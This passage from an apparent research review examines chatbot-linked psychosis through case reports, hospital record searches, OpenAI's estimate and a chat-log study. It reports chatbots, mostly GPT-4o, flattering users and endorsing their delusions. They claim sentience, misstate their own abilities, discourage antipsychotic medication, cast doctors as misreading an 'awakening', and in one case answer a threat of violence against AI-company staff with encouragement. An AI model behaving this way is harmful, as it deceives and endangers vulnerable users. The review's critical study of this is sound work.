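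The Wall Street Journal found similar language in ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online since 2023. According to Platformer's summary, the Journal analysed 96,000 chats and found dozens in which ChatGPT made delusional or otherworldly claims to users who seemed to believe them. We can't infer from this how common such conversations are, because people choose which chats to publish.

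The vocabulary shared across these groups most likely arose because users were talking to the same model, whose training favoured certain themes, and because they read and copied one another's posts. Members may instead see it as proof that a single being is speaking through many separate chats.

*Harm to the mental and psychological health of the average user*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that a Russian user called Vasily was editing sound with ChatGPT when it began to praise him, swear and invent terms. It also remembered things from his other chats. He took this as a sign of something unusual and investigated. ChatGPT then convinced him that it had superpowers and had passed them on to him, and urged him to publish material containing hidden markers.

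Vasily broke away from that belief, but the manipulation frightened him, and he looked for the markers on other websites. He found people who said that ChatGPT had put them in contact with the "creators of the world", and concluded that it controlled an organised cell. Others probably had been through something similar, but a widely used model that flatters its users and elaborates on their ideas could produce many such stories without any organisation. Vasily's account is unverified, and the only reply on the page asks for parts of the conversation log.

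404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that the moderators of r/accelerate, a Reddit forum for AI enthusiasts, had banned more than 100 people who believed they had made an incredible discovery or "created a god or become a god". One moderator blamed language models for flattering unstable people. The moderators were judging strangers from their posts, and some of the people they banned may have been joking or playing a part. They also banned people quietly and without explanation, so someone who already felt silenced by an AI company could treat a real ban as further evidence.

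People who believe a chatbot persona has awakened often also believe that its maker is holding it captive. One user in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) resolved to stop paying "the corporation that keeps you enslaved in here". People who believe this interpret a refusal as the company silencing the persona, and a colder tone as a sign that someone has replaced or restrained it.

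The September routing would have fitted this belief unusually well. One of the rerouted messages Lex found was a question about how the view of "Nexus" differed from the language model's, and The Decoder lists questions about a model's awareness among the triggers. A believer who asked her persona whether it was conscious could therefore have received a stiffer answer from another model.

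## Clinical cases, patient records and estimates of frequency

Psychiatrists who write up a case can use evidence that reporters rarely see, such as blood tests, prescriptions, interviews with relatives and notes on how the patient did afterwards. To make a diagnosis, they also have to consider what besides the chatbot could have made the patient ill. Nearly all the cases published so far had another possible cause.

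### A dead brother and a change of model

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), one of the first detailed reports, came from San Francisco. It describes a 26-year-old woman, referred to as Ms A, who worked in medicine and understood how language models work but had never used a chatbot. She took venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and methylphenidate, a stimulant, for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had no history of psychosis or mania.

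Ms A started using GPT-4o after being on call had left her 36 hours short of sleep. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she asked ChatGPT whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". During another sleepless night, she gave it more details about him and pressed it to "unlock" information. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

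The word "unlock" implies that the information existed and that something was holding it back. A person who believes this could easily see a warning as part of what was blocking access, although the case report does not establish that Ms A did.

Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast. She believed she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Doctors stopped the methylphenidate, tapered the venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions cleared on the third, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days with a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis. Her doctors had not ruled out bipolar disorder.

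Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. Ms A went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler and asked it for therapy. The software had by then automatically moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". The phrase suggests that she thought she had steered GPT-4o into its earlier answers, which was fairly accurate. She does not seem to have taken this difficulty as a sign that anyone was hiding her brother from her.

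Three months after the first episode, she lost sleep while travelling by air and became psychotic again. She again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She recovered on cariprazine within three days.

Pierre and colleagues report both the less compliant model and the new hostile belief without linking them. The lost sleep, the stimulant and the lack of an antipsychotic are enough to explain the relapse, although the two could seem connected because a chatbot that stops cooperating might appear to have changed sides. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University, likewise told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that ChatGPT was unlikely to be the sole cause of her illness.

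### A mania and two sets of medical advice

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on a full clinical assessment and a transcript of the patient's conversation with GPT-4o. The patient was a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event, he had taken about 10 grams of dried magic mushrooms and a liquid preparation of the same drug, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in total over six nights. By the time his partner and a friend took him to an emergency department, he believed that the experience had rewired and perfected his brain and that scientists ought to study it.

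GPT-4o sensibly advised him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. Most of its replies were far more flattering. "Your brain isn't fried," it wrote. "It's finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, it answered that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care".

He also asked why he was in hospital. ChatGPT replied that his experience could look like mania or psychosis "from the outside, without the full context of your inner awakening". This implied that doctors would inevitably mistake an awakening for an illness, which gave him a reason to dismiss the diagnosis without considering it and made his belief harder to correct. When he asked whether ChatGPT's answers were correct, it assured him that they were "correct for your situation", but this assurance was no more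 reliable than the answers themselves.

In the emergency department he refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and told staff that a chatbot's advice had influenced his decision. The transcript contains advice against the drug. Doctors judged that he lacked the capacity to decide about admission and detained him. On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine, and his care plan included "no ChatGPT". Within two weeks he was sleeping normally and his grandiose ideas had faded. During a later stay in a private unit he stopped the olanzapine and still recovered, which counts against a diagnosis of schizophrenia.

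Shah and Morrin diagnosed a patient with a manic episode brought on by drugs. They call the chatbot's contribution to the episode speculative and consider the drugs a more likely cause. The evidence that ChatGPT affected his treatment is stronger, because it includes both his statement at the time and the transcript.

After recovering, the man said that newer versions of ChatGPT seemed "less human and a bit more robotic", and he hoped the change was meant to protect vulnerable people like him. Many users who noticed a similar change when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o took it as an insult or a betrayal. He had much the same evidence about OpenAI's motives as they did, but his illness had given him a reason to welcome the change.

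### A student with no psychiatric history

In August 2026, two psychiatrists described the case of a Danish man in his twenties, which drugs and earlier illness cannot explain. One of the psychiatrists, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, had warned in 2023 that such cases might occur.

Neither the man nor his family had a history of mental illness. About three months before he went into hospital, while working on his master's thesis, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. The assessment felt to him "as though it knew me". Over the next four weeks, he and ChatGPT developed the idea of a secret resistance movement, "the Herd", with roots at the beginning of the universe. He came to believe that he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT urged him to keep his thoughts from people who did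 not understand him.

He spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament, until the security service asked him to leave. After he contacted several politicians, his family took him to a psychiatric emergency department. He agreed to be admitted, but he became so agitated on the ward that doctors detained him and gave him one injection of lorazepam, a sedative, against his will. He left after five days with a prescription for olanzapine, which he never took. He later said he had still been psychotic and had known what to say to get out. Three weeks after he left, his delusions had gone, and at seven months he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

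He had mentioned at the emergency department that some of his ideas came from conversations with ChatGPT, but nobody asked him more about it. He kept writing to ChatGPT from the ward, and its replies continued to confirm his beliefs. About six months later he read a newspaper article whose reporters had looked for Danish cases and found none, and he contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist then read the whole chat log and saw how grandiose the delusions had been. The final diagnosis was a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

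The man is certain that "if I hadn't had access to ChatGPT, it would never have happened". His psychiatrists say they fully agree, although they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot. The timing supports their view, since he uploaded 200 pages of his diary about a month before his family noticed a marked change in him. But the upload may itself have been a sign that he was already changing, and early mania is easy to miss. His family recalled that he slept less than usual on the trip where they first noticed something, though his smartwatch generally recorded about eight hours a night. He was also under heavy strain, with a relative dying and both parents newly ill.

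A first manic episode often comes in early adulthood and can occur without a family history, so the psychiatrists' conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. But his case weakens the argument that chatbots affect only people who take drugs or already have a diagnosis.

### Two younger patients

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to an emergency department in London after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, strange behaviour and confusion that came and went. She had a slight fever and a fast pulse. She heard the voices of ancestors and politicians and believed that other people could hear her thoughts. Fever with fluctuating confusion can be a sign of a brain infection or another physical illness, so doctors investigated her extensively on a children's ward but found no physical cause.

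Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages she had sent to a chatbot over the previous three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She was lonely and had been bullied and romantically rejected. She also had a history of anxiety and low mood, had relatives with mood disorders, probably had a viral infection, and regularly drank highly caffeinated energy drinks.

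Olanzapine and a short course of sedatives cleared the girl's manic symptoms within three weeks. About two months after her first visit to hospital she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar affective disorder. That diagnosis makes the case look more like the first episode of a long-term illness. If Aquilina had written it up earlier, it would have looked like a brief psychosis that ended soon after she lost her phone. The chatbot may still have helped to bring on the episode. It could have done so without flattering her, by keeping her awake, since she recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to it.

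The second patient was psychotic before he began using a chatbot heavily. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (2026), Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe a man of 19 who believed he was receiving coded messages through online media and avoided drinking water in case it dissolved them. Six weeks of the antipsychotic paliperidone had helped him only a little. A peer-support worker found that he was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

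The doctors switched him to injections of the same drug, later given monthly, so that he no longer had to decide every day whether to take it. They did not argue about whether Noah was right. With his agreement, they deleted the chat history, turned off the chatbot's memory and limited him to short, supervised tasks. He had helped plan these changes, so he would know why if Noah seemed to have forgotten him. Over about three months he held his delusions less firmly, and he complained that the chatbot had misled him about his medication. His improvement coincided with the injections, so it is hard to say whether the restrictions on Noah also helped.

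### Unexplained behaviour in the clinical literature

None of these five patients is known to have treated a refusal, an error or a vanished message as proof of a delusion. Ms A's case comes closest, because her chatbot changed and she came to believe that it was attacking her. A few other reports involve AI and paranoia. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a case of psychosis involving both AI and drugs. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises the case. The patient was a 41-year-old man with a history of drug-induced psychosis. He had barely slept, had been working longer and longer hours with AI tools, and believed that unseen forces were targeting him because of this work. The summary mentions no puzzling behaviour by the software.

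The 35 clinical cases that Abesadze and colleagues say they examined are actually 35 publications, some of which are opinion pieces or reviews. One entry is a 56-year-old man whose details match those of Stein-Erik Soelberg, so it probably comes from press coverage of his case. Another is a 60-year-old man who became paranoid and hallucinated after he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, based on information from a chatbot. Bromide poisoning caused his symptoms, so he would have become just as ill if he had found the suggestion in a book.

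Refusals and malfunctions are missing from these reports, perhaps because GPT-4o, which mostly went along with what these patients said, gave them few refusals to interpret. Doctors may also not have asked about such events. Shah and Morrin recommend asking patients which chatbots they use, how often, for what purpose and with what effect on work and relationships. Doctors could also ask whether the chatbot has ever done something the patient could not explain, and what the patient made of it. Until doctors routinely ask this, the lack of reports is weak evidence that such events are rare.

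The published cases are also unlikely to be typical, because several come from researchers who were already interested in the subject. Karthik Sarma, who objects to the term "AI psychosis", co-wrote the report on Ms A, and Hamilton Morrin co-wrote the review of possible mechanisms by Augustin and colleagues. Østergaard had called for case reports as the first of three lines of research, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. People looking for a connection are more likely to ask about chatbots, request the chat log and give the chatbot a central place in the story.

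### Searching patients' records

Researchers can get a less selective picture by searching the notes of every patient in a hospital system. For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* (2025), Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched 10.7 million notes written between September 2022 and June 2025 on 53,974 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT suggested when asked.

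The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use had possibly harmed 38 patients. The most common problem was delusions, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6 and eating disorders in 5. Another 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely. The researchers could not describe individual patients because readers might have identified them, so the paper does not show whether any of the 11 had a delusion about a refusal.

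Aarhus University's *New research* quotes Østergaard as saying that the 38 patients are only "the tip of the iceberg". The search probably did fail to find many others, because staff did not systematically ask patients about chatbots and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only "AI" or Gemini. The Danish student's case shows how little a note may contain even when a patient brings up ChatGPT himself. Mentions of chatbots rose over time, but Østergaard attributes part of this to greater awareness among staff. The number could also be too high, because the two readers had to decide only that chatbot use might have contributed to a problem.

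The American study that found so many first episodes of psychosis used a similar method. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. An earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, gives "ChatGPT" and "AI" as examples of the search terms. The team kept only patients diagnosed with psychosis and discarded irrelevant matches, which left 73 people.

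In 28 of the 73 patients, chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis. Another 17 had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions involving AI, but their notes did not mention chatbot use. People can build a new technology into a delusion without using it, as earlier patients did with the internet.

Bergson and colleagues also sorted the 28 patients with harmful chatbot use by the chatbot roles that Torous and his colleagues had proposed. The chatbot was an amplifier in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in 6, a catalyst in 3 and a co-author in none. One case fitted none of the roles. The team worked from doctors' notes without chat logs, so co-authorship would have been hard to recognise.

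Seventeen of the 28, or 61 per cent, were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users and 8 of the 28 people with delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people whose psychosis is just starting are "hungry for answers" about experiences that make no sense to them. Doctors may also take a fuller history from someone they are seeing for the first time, which would make them more likely to learn of any chatbot use. The groups are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

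Most of the 17 patients in a first psychotic episode had earlier psychiatric problems. Of all 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital, so at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode had a history of medication and at least 5 had an earlier hospital stay.

Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Bergson and colleagues note that the timing is consistent with that model's sycophancy having contributed, but they cannot establish that the model was responsible. The period after the release was longer than the period before it, and over the same years many more people began using chatbots and doctors heard much more about them.

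### OpenAI's estimate and why the figures do not compare

Hospital records include only people who seek treatment, but OpenAI can look for signs of psychosis in the conversations themselves. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.01 per cent of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Shah and Morrin convert the rate for users into 560,000 people a week. *An update on our mental health-related work*, which OpenAI published in February 2026, reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new rate. Multiplying the new total by the old rate would give 630,000, but this assumes the rate stayed the same through several changes of model.

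OpenAI warns that its system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases. When a condition is rare, even a few errors per thousand people can produce more false alarms than real cases. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 shows such signs in a given week, and that the system catches 90 per cent of these users but wrongly flags 6 in every 10,000 others. It would flag 6.9 users in 10,000, or about 0.07 per cent, and only 13 per cent of them would be real cases. These error rates are invented, as OpenAI did not publish the real ones with its estimate. The true number of affected users could also be higher than the estimate, because the system misses some people and others never mention their delusions to ChatGPT.

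| | Danish records | Vanderbilt records | OpenAI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People searched | 53,974 psychiatric patients | 215,712 people who received mental health care | Everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week |
| Period | 33 months | 40 months | One week |
| What counted | Chatbot use that may have harmed the patient's mental health | Chatbot use that appeared to worsen a diagnosed psychosis | Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause |
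| Result | 38 people (0.07%), of whom 11 had delusions (0.02%) | 28 people (0.013%) | 0.07% of users |

The Danish and OpenAI percentages match only by coincidence. Most of the 38 Danish patients had problems other than delusions, and OpenAI did not assess whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone. A man with long-standing schizophrenia who mentions a delusion while asking for a recipe could count towards OpenAI's 0.07 per cent, but the Vanderbilt team would have classed his chatbot use as neutral. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 1 person in 300, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many whose psychosis is unrelated to it.

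The periods also differ. OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07 per cent would be the same for a whole year if the same people showed signs of psychosis every week, but would rise to about 3.6 per cent if they were different people each week. The real yearly figure must lie between these extremes, and OpenAI could work it out from its own data.

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013 per cent "converges with" OpenAI's figures, but OpenAI's figure for users is more than five times as large, and its similar figure of 0.01 per cent is a share of messages, not people. The Vanderbilt percentage is also hard to interpret by itself, because only patients diagnosed with psychosis could count as cases, while the total includes everyone who received mental health care, whether or not they had psychosis or had ever used a chatbot. A doctor would learn more from the share of chatbot users with psychosis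 who got worse, but neither record study collected the information needed to calculate it.

Other counts have even less to compare them with. The Human Line has gathered 185 reports, but nobody knows how many users they represent. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarises a New York Times survey, published in January 2026, in which more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences. A forensic psychiatrist in California said that chatbots had intensified the delusions of 2 of the roughly 30 people she had evaluated over violent felony charges in a year. A psychologist at Vanderbilt reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. The record search found only 28 patients at the whole centre in more than three years, so seven is a lot for one psychologist. That psychologist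 may have seen an unusual share of these patients, or many cases may never have reached the notes in a form the search could find.

### Which came first

Doctors should see patients whose heavy chatbot use came before their symptoms if chatbots make psychosis worse, but they would also see many of the same patients if psychosis led people to chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) notes that people in a first episode often use search engines to look up their strange perceptions, and that they can now use a chatbot instead. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2026) reports evidence that people at raised risk of psychosis are more prone to problematic use of digital media in general. The high share of first episodes at Vanderbilt fits both explanations. Sheffield's remark about people who are hungry for answers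 could describe both how psychosis leads someone to start using a chatbot and why the chatbot then does harm.

Mania could produce the same pattern. It makes people talkative, sleepless and full of plans, and a chatbot will reply at four in the morning when friends have stopped answering. Long chats might then be a symptom of the mania, like the repeated showers of Sarma's patient.

When doctors suspect that a drug has caused a symptom, they check whether it disappears after the patient stops taking the drug and returns when they start again. Ms A's history looks a little like this, because she recovered in hospital and relapsed after going back to ChatGPT. But her sleep, stimulant and antipsychotic also changed, and any of these could explain both the recovery and the relapse. Similarly, Shah and Morrin's patient stopped taking drugs, started sleeping and took olanzapine at about the same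 time as he lost access to ChatGPT.

Sleep is especially hard to account for. Comparing heavy and light chatbot users who sleep equally well would rule out lost sleep as the explanation for any difference between them. But if chatbots harm people partly by keeping them awake, as the 13-year-old's account suggests they might, this comparison would also hide some of the harm. Researchers would need to know whether the sleeplessness or the long conversations began first.

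*The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a literature review, concludes that existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That is fair for the onset of illness, but the evidence for effects on treatment is somewhat better. One patient refused an antipsychotic after ChatGPT had advised against it, and another's chatbot encouraged him to skip doses. Both might have refused anyway, since many people with psychosis don't think they are ill. Still, a chat log can show what advice a patient received before a particular decision, but not what caused a psychosis that developed over months.

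### What a prospective study would need

A prospective study follows people from before they become ill, so that researchers can see what changed first. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) argues that the risk builds up over days or weeks, and that compulsive use, broken sleep and withdrawal from other people may come before a crisis. Researchers would therefore need to take frequent measurements, and could collect timestamped chat logs, record sleep with a wearable device, test for drugs and note any change in medication. Clinicians assessing symptoms should not know how much each person uses a chatbot, because this could influence their ratings.

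According to UCSF Magazine, Sarma's group has begun part of this work by inviting patients at the university's psychiatric clinics to send in their chat logs, which it will compare with what it knows about their mental health. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes plans for a joint study with Stanford that would also use treatment records. The dates in the logs may show whether a patient's chatbot use rose before or after the first symptoms. Because these people are already patients, researchers will learn little from them about users who never became ill.

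Because psychosis is rare, a study of the general population would have to be very large. Perhaps 3 people in 10,000 develop a psychotic disorder in a given year. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate among heavy chatbot users, researchers would have to follow nearly 80,000 heavy users and as many other people for a year. They would need far fewer if they recruited people already at high risk, such as those with mild or brief psychotic symptoms. If 10 per cent of the light users in such a group became psychotic and 20 per cent of the heavy users did, about 200 of each would be enough. If the rates were 10 and 15 per cent, the study would need nearly 700 of each.

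Even a large study of this kind would have trouble separating the effect of heavy chatbot use from the effect of whatever led people to it. An experiment would do this better. Researchers could not ethically assign people to a chatbot they expected to make them ill, but they could offer a randomly chosen half of the participants help to use chatbots less. If that half then had fewer or milder psychotic symptoms than the rest, chatbot use would probably account for some of the difference.

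To study unexplained behaviour in particular, researchers would also need the chatbot company's records of refusals, deleted messages and changes of model, and they would have to ask users soon afterwards what they thought had happened. Because chatbots' replies are partly random, chance sometimes decides which of two people asking similar borderline questions gets a refusal. With enough such pairs, researchers could check whether the people who were refused were more suspicious a week later than those who got an answer.

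## Chat logs, interviews and reports from affected users

Nobody has yet published a study of that kind, but some people who say that a chatbot harmed them have given researchers their chat logs. Jared Moore, the Stanford computer scientist who commented on Torres's case, led a team that analysed logs from 19 of them for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. They show who raised an idea and how the other replied, which hospital notes rarely do. They don't include diagnoses, and some of the 19 people had already appeared in well-known press stories, so this evidence partly overlaps with press reports.

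A few heavy users account for much of the collection. One person's log contains 121,415 messages, or 31 per cent of the total, while five people supplied a single conversation each. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Among messages for which the model was identified, 81 per cent involved GPT-4o and about 12 per cent GPT-5, so the logs mostly record conversations with a model that OpenAI has since retired.

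### How a language model coded the messages

The team wrote 28 codes, each describing something a message might do, such as implying that the chatbot is sentient or expressing loneliness. A language model read every message and the three before it, then scored how well each relevant code fitted the message, from 0 to 10. A message counted as a match if it scored at least 7 or 9, depending on the code.

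To check the results, the researchers took ten messages the model had flagged and ten random ones for each code, 560 in all. Three people judged each message without seeing the model's answer. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when two coders agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.613 among the human coders and 0.566 between the model and the human majority.

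Most of the model's errors were false alarms. It flagged 49 of the 280 random messages, while most human coders would have flagged only 25. If this held for all the logs, the published rates would on average be nearly twice those human coders would have found.

The number of errors also varied widely between codes, as the last column of this table shows. These counts are rough because each code was checked on only 20 messages.

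| What the message did | Average rate across users | Flagged messages that most human coders confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praised or encouraged the user | 65% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misstated its own abilities | 36.7% of chatbot messages | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot restated what the user had said | 36.3% of chatbot messages | 3 of 9 |
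| Chatbot endorsed a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| User endorsed a delusion | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |

The code for misstated abilities is the most relevant to unexplained behaviour, because it would cover false claims like ChatGPT's statement to Allan Brooks that it had reported his conversation to OpenAI. It is also among the least reliable codes. The paper's text gives the model's kappa for it as 0.08, but the table of individual codes gives 0.25, which matches the table's counts. Both values are poor. If people rejected the same share of all flagged messages as they did in the sample they checked, the true rate would be about 13 per cent rather than 37.

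### Flattery, romance and violence

More than 70 per cent of chatbot messages matched at least one of the six codes for sycophancy, and more than 45 per cent of all messages showed some sign of delusion. Both categories are broad, since they count restating what the user said as sycophancy and mystical talk of awakening as a sign of delusion. The paper has no logs from unaffected users for comparison, so GPT-4o may have been this sycophantic with everyone. Moore and colleagues say their codes describe what happened in these conversations and cannot distinguish delusional conversations from others.

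The chatbots endorsed delusions in a larger share of their messages than the users did, and in all but one log the chatbot repeatedly claimed or implied that it was sentient. Moore says in Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) that some users thought they had found "a uniquely conscious chatbot".

The paper says in one place that all 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot and in another that 15 did. Both could be true, because its table counts only users with at least five such messages, which gives 15. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within three messages were 7.4 times the usual odds. Part of this increase may reflect the difference between users who had a romance with their chatbot and users who did not.

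Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at a similar point. Romance may have kept people talking, or absorbed users may have both talked longer and exchanged more romantic messages. Either way, the software is most likely to drop early messages from long conversations, so the most attached users may also see the most unexplained memory lapses.

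The numbers on violence conflict more seriously. The language model flagged 133 messages in which users seemed to express violent thoughts, and two researchers confirmed 82 of them by hand. The body of the paper says that chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 17 per cent of these cases. A figure in the paper and the team's later summary both give 33.3 per cent, and give 16.7 per cent as the share in which chatbots discouraged violence. The body of the paper probably reports the rate of discouragement as the rate of encouragement by mistake.

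Even the corrected figure is uncertain, because nobody checked the chatbots' replies by hand. In the test of the coding, people confirmed only three of the ten messages that the model had flagged as facilitating violence. The model may be more accurate on replies to an explicit threat. However, only two users sent five or more violent messages, so the percentage is weak evidence about chatbots in general. After the 69 messages that expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4 per cent of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9 per cent. There are similar doubts about the coding of these replies.

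One of the violent messages came from a user who wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted revenge after that, take it "with her beside you".

### Testing whether a persona is still the same

Throughout the logs, users feared that the company would erase a chatbot persona. They devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot's memory from one chat to the next, and to check that it was still theirs. Moore and his team thought this fear contributed to delusions about AI developers, including one user's belief that OpenAI was committing genocide. That user later died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

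Another user invented a greeting, "the wave is fleeting", to authenticate the chatbot at the start of a session. The rituals grew more elaborate, and the user came to believe that the chatbot was building them a special AI system and that someone was watching them.

A password proves identity only if an impostor cannot give the right answer. With a chatbot, the answer depends on whether the greeting appears in the text that the model receives. A different model can pass the test if the software has saved a note about the greeting, and the original model will probably fail if the note is missing. Random sampling can also change the reply from one day to the next. A user who doesn't know this could easily take a failed test as proof that somebody had replaced the chatbot.

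Someone else wrote that they wanted to reach "Really her. Not an opsec puppet" ("opsec" is military slang for keeping operations secret), and claimed to have met "actually her" twice since her death. This resembles the Capgras delusion, in which a person believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. The chatbot version starts from a more reasonable suspicion, because companies do put new models behind an old name.

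A third user, who engaged in sexual roleplay with a chatbot, asked it for a message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. It wrote one describing the persona as "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". The user pasted this into one conversation after another and kept revising it. The chatbot said the message had caused "emergent behavior" and that the user had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding".

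A language model will usually play a character that is described to it, so the user had in effect written a system prompt. The chatbot invented a grander explanation, which also let the user account for any chat in which the character did not appear, since the safeguards might have suppressed the character.

### Who brought up suppression

The user who asked about the solvent thought of suppression herself after the chatbot refused, but in at least one of the logs the chatbot supplied the idea. The user in that log had been discussing AI sentience and cited articles and the opinions of people they knew as evidence against it, which the chatbot dismissed. The user came to believe that the chatbot was being "tormented", and the chatbot persuaded them that they were in "danger" because they had discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress".

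The paper's short account of this case includes no refusal or malfunction, but a refusal or malfunction after such a warning could easily seem to confirm it.

Some chatbots described their own output as abnormal. One wrote, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." Another said it resented having to "disappear on command" to make someone comfortable, which presents an ordinary interruption as coercion. In a third message, a chatbot called a persona's apparent memory of the user "proof" and added, "That is not default behavior." A model has no record of how it behaves with other users, so these chatbots had little basis for saying what was standard.

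Users also noticed oddities themselves. One pointed out that the chatbot had used the word "felt" about itself, and concluded that this was "not correct operating function as normal". Another was puzzled by the chatbot's changing account of what it could access, writing "sometimes you tell me you do, sometimes you tell me you don't". This user no longer knew what to believe but did not, at least in that message, build a theory on the contradiction. Inconsistent explanations can therefore weaken trust in a chatbot as well as feed suspicion. The researchers chose these messages to illustrate their codes, so they show that such reactions occur but not how often.

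Three of the 19 users felt that someone was watching them. One asked the chatbot, "There are others watching, aren't there". A chatbot also made surveillance sound like a normal stage of success by promising one user that they would be "Interviewed", "Monitored (a little)" and "Validated".

### What the codes leave out

The 28 codes don't record whether a user encountered an error, a vanished message or a change of tone, and they cover refusals only when a chatbot is discouraging suicide or violence. They also don't record how users interpreted any of these events. Persecutory beliefs have no separate code and are grouped with other user delusions, such as theories of faster-than-light travel. How often these users treated unexplained behaviour as evidence for their beliefs is therefore unknown.

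The closest code covers chatbot messages that explain away counterevidence, for example by shifting the goalposts or making claims that nothing could disprove. Such replies could help make a belief immune to contrary evidence. The model flagged 6,145 messages, an average of 2.7 per cent of chatbot messages. But when people checked 20 messages for this code, the majority found no genuine examples, so the 2.7 per cent figure is close to worthless.

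The team also discarded some relevant evidence when preparing the files. ChatGPT saves a conversation as a branching tree, with a new branch each time the user edits a message or asks for another reply. The researchers kept one branch per conversation, normally the one the user ended on. If the chatbot refused a request and the user asked for another reply, the refusal would usually be on a discarded branch. The team also removed system text, context text and other messages that users never see but that can affect replies. These choices were reasonable for a study of what people read and wrote, but they make anomalies harder to find and explain.

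Researchers could still answer part of the question from the original files. These identify the models for 11 of the users, so a researcher could look for mid-conversation model changes and read what the user wrote next. It would also be easy to add a code for reactions to refusals, though it would have to be checked on many more than 20 messages. So far, the logs have mainly been reused in *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbots.

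### How long one message's influence lasts

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the logs of the same 19 people to study whether chatbots influence delusional users or merely echo them. They labelled each of 390,447 messages by whether it endorsed a delusion. They then estimated how much the user and the chatbot influenced each other, and how much each influenced their own later messages.

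For a message from the user, the model is

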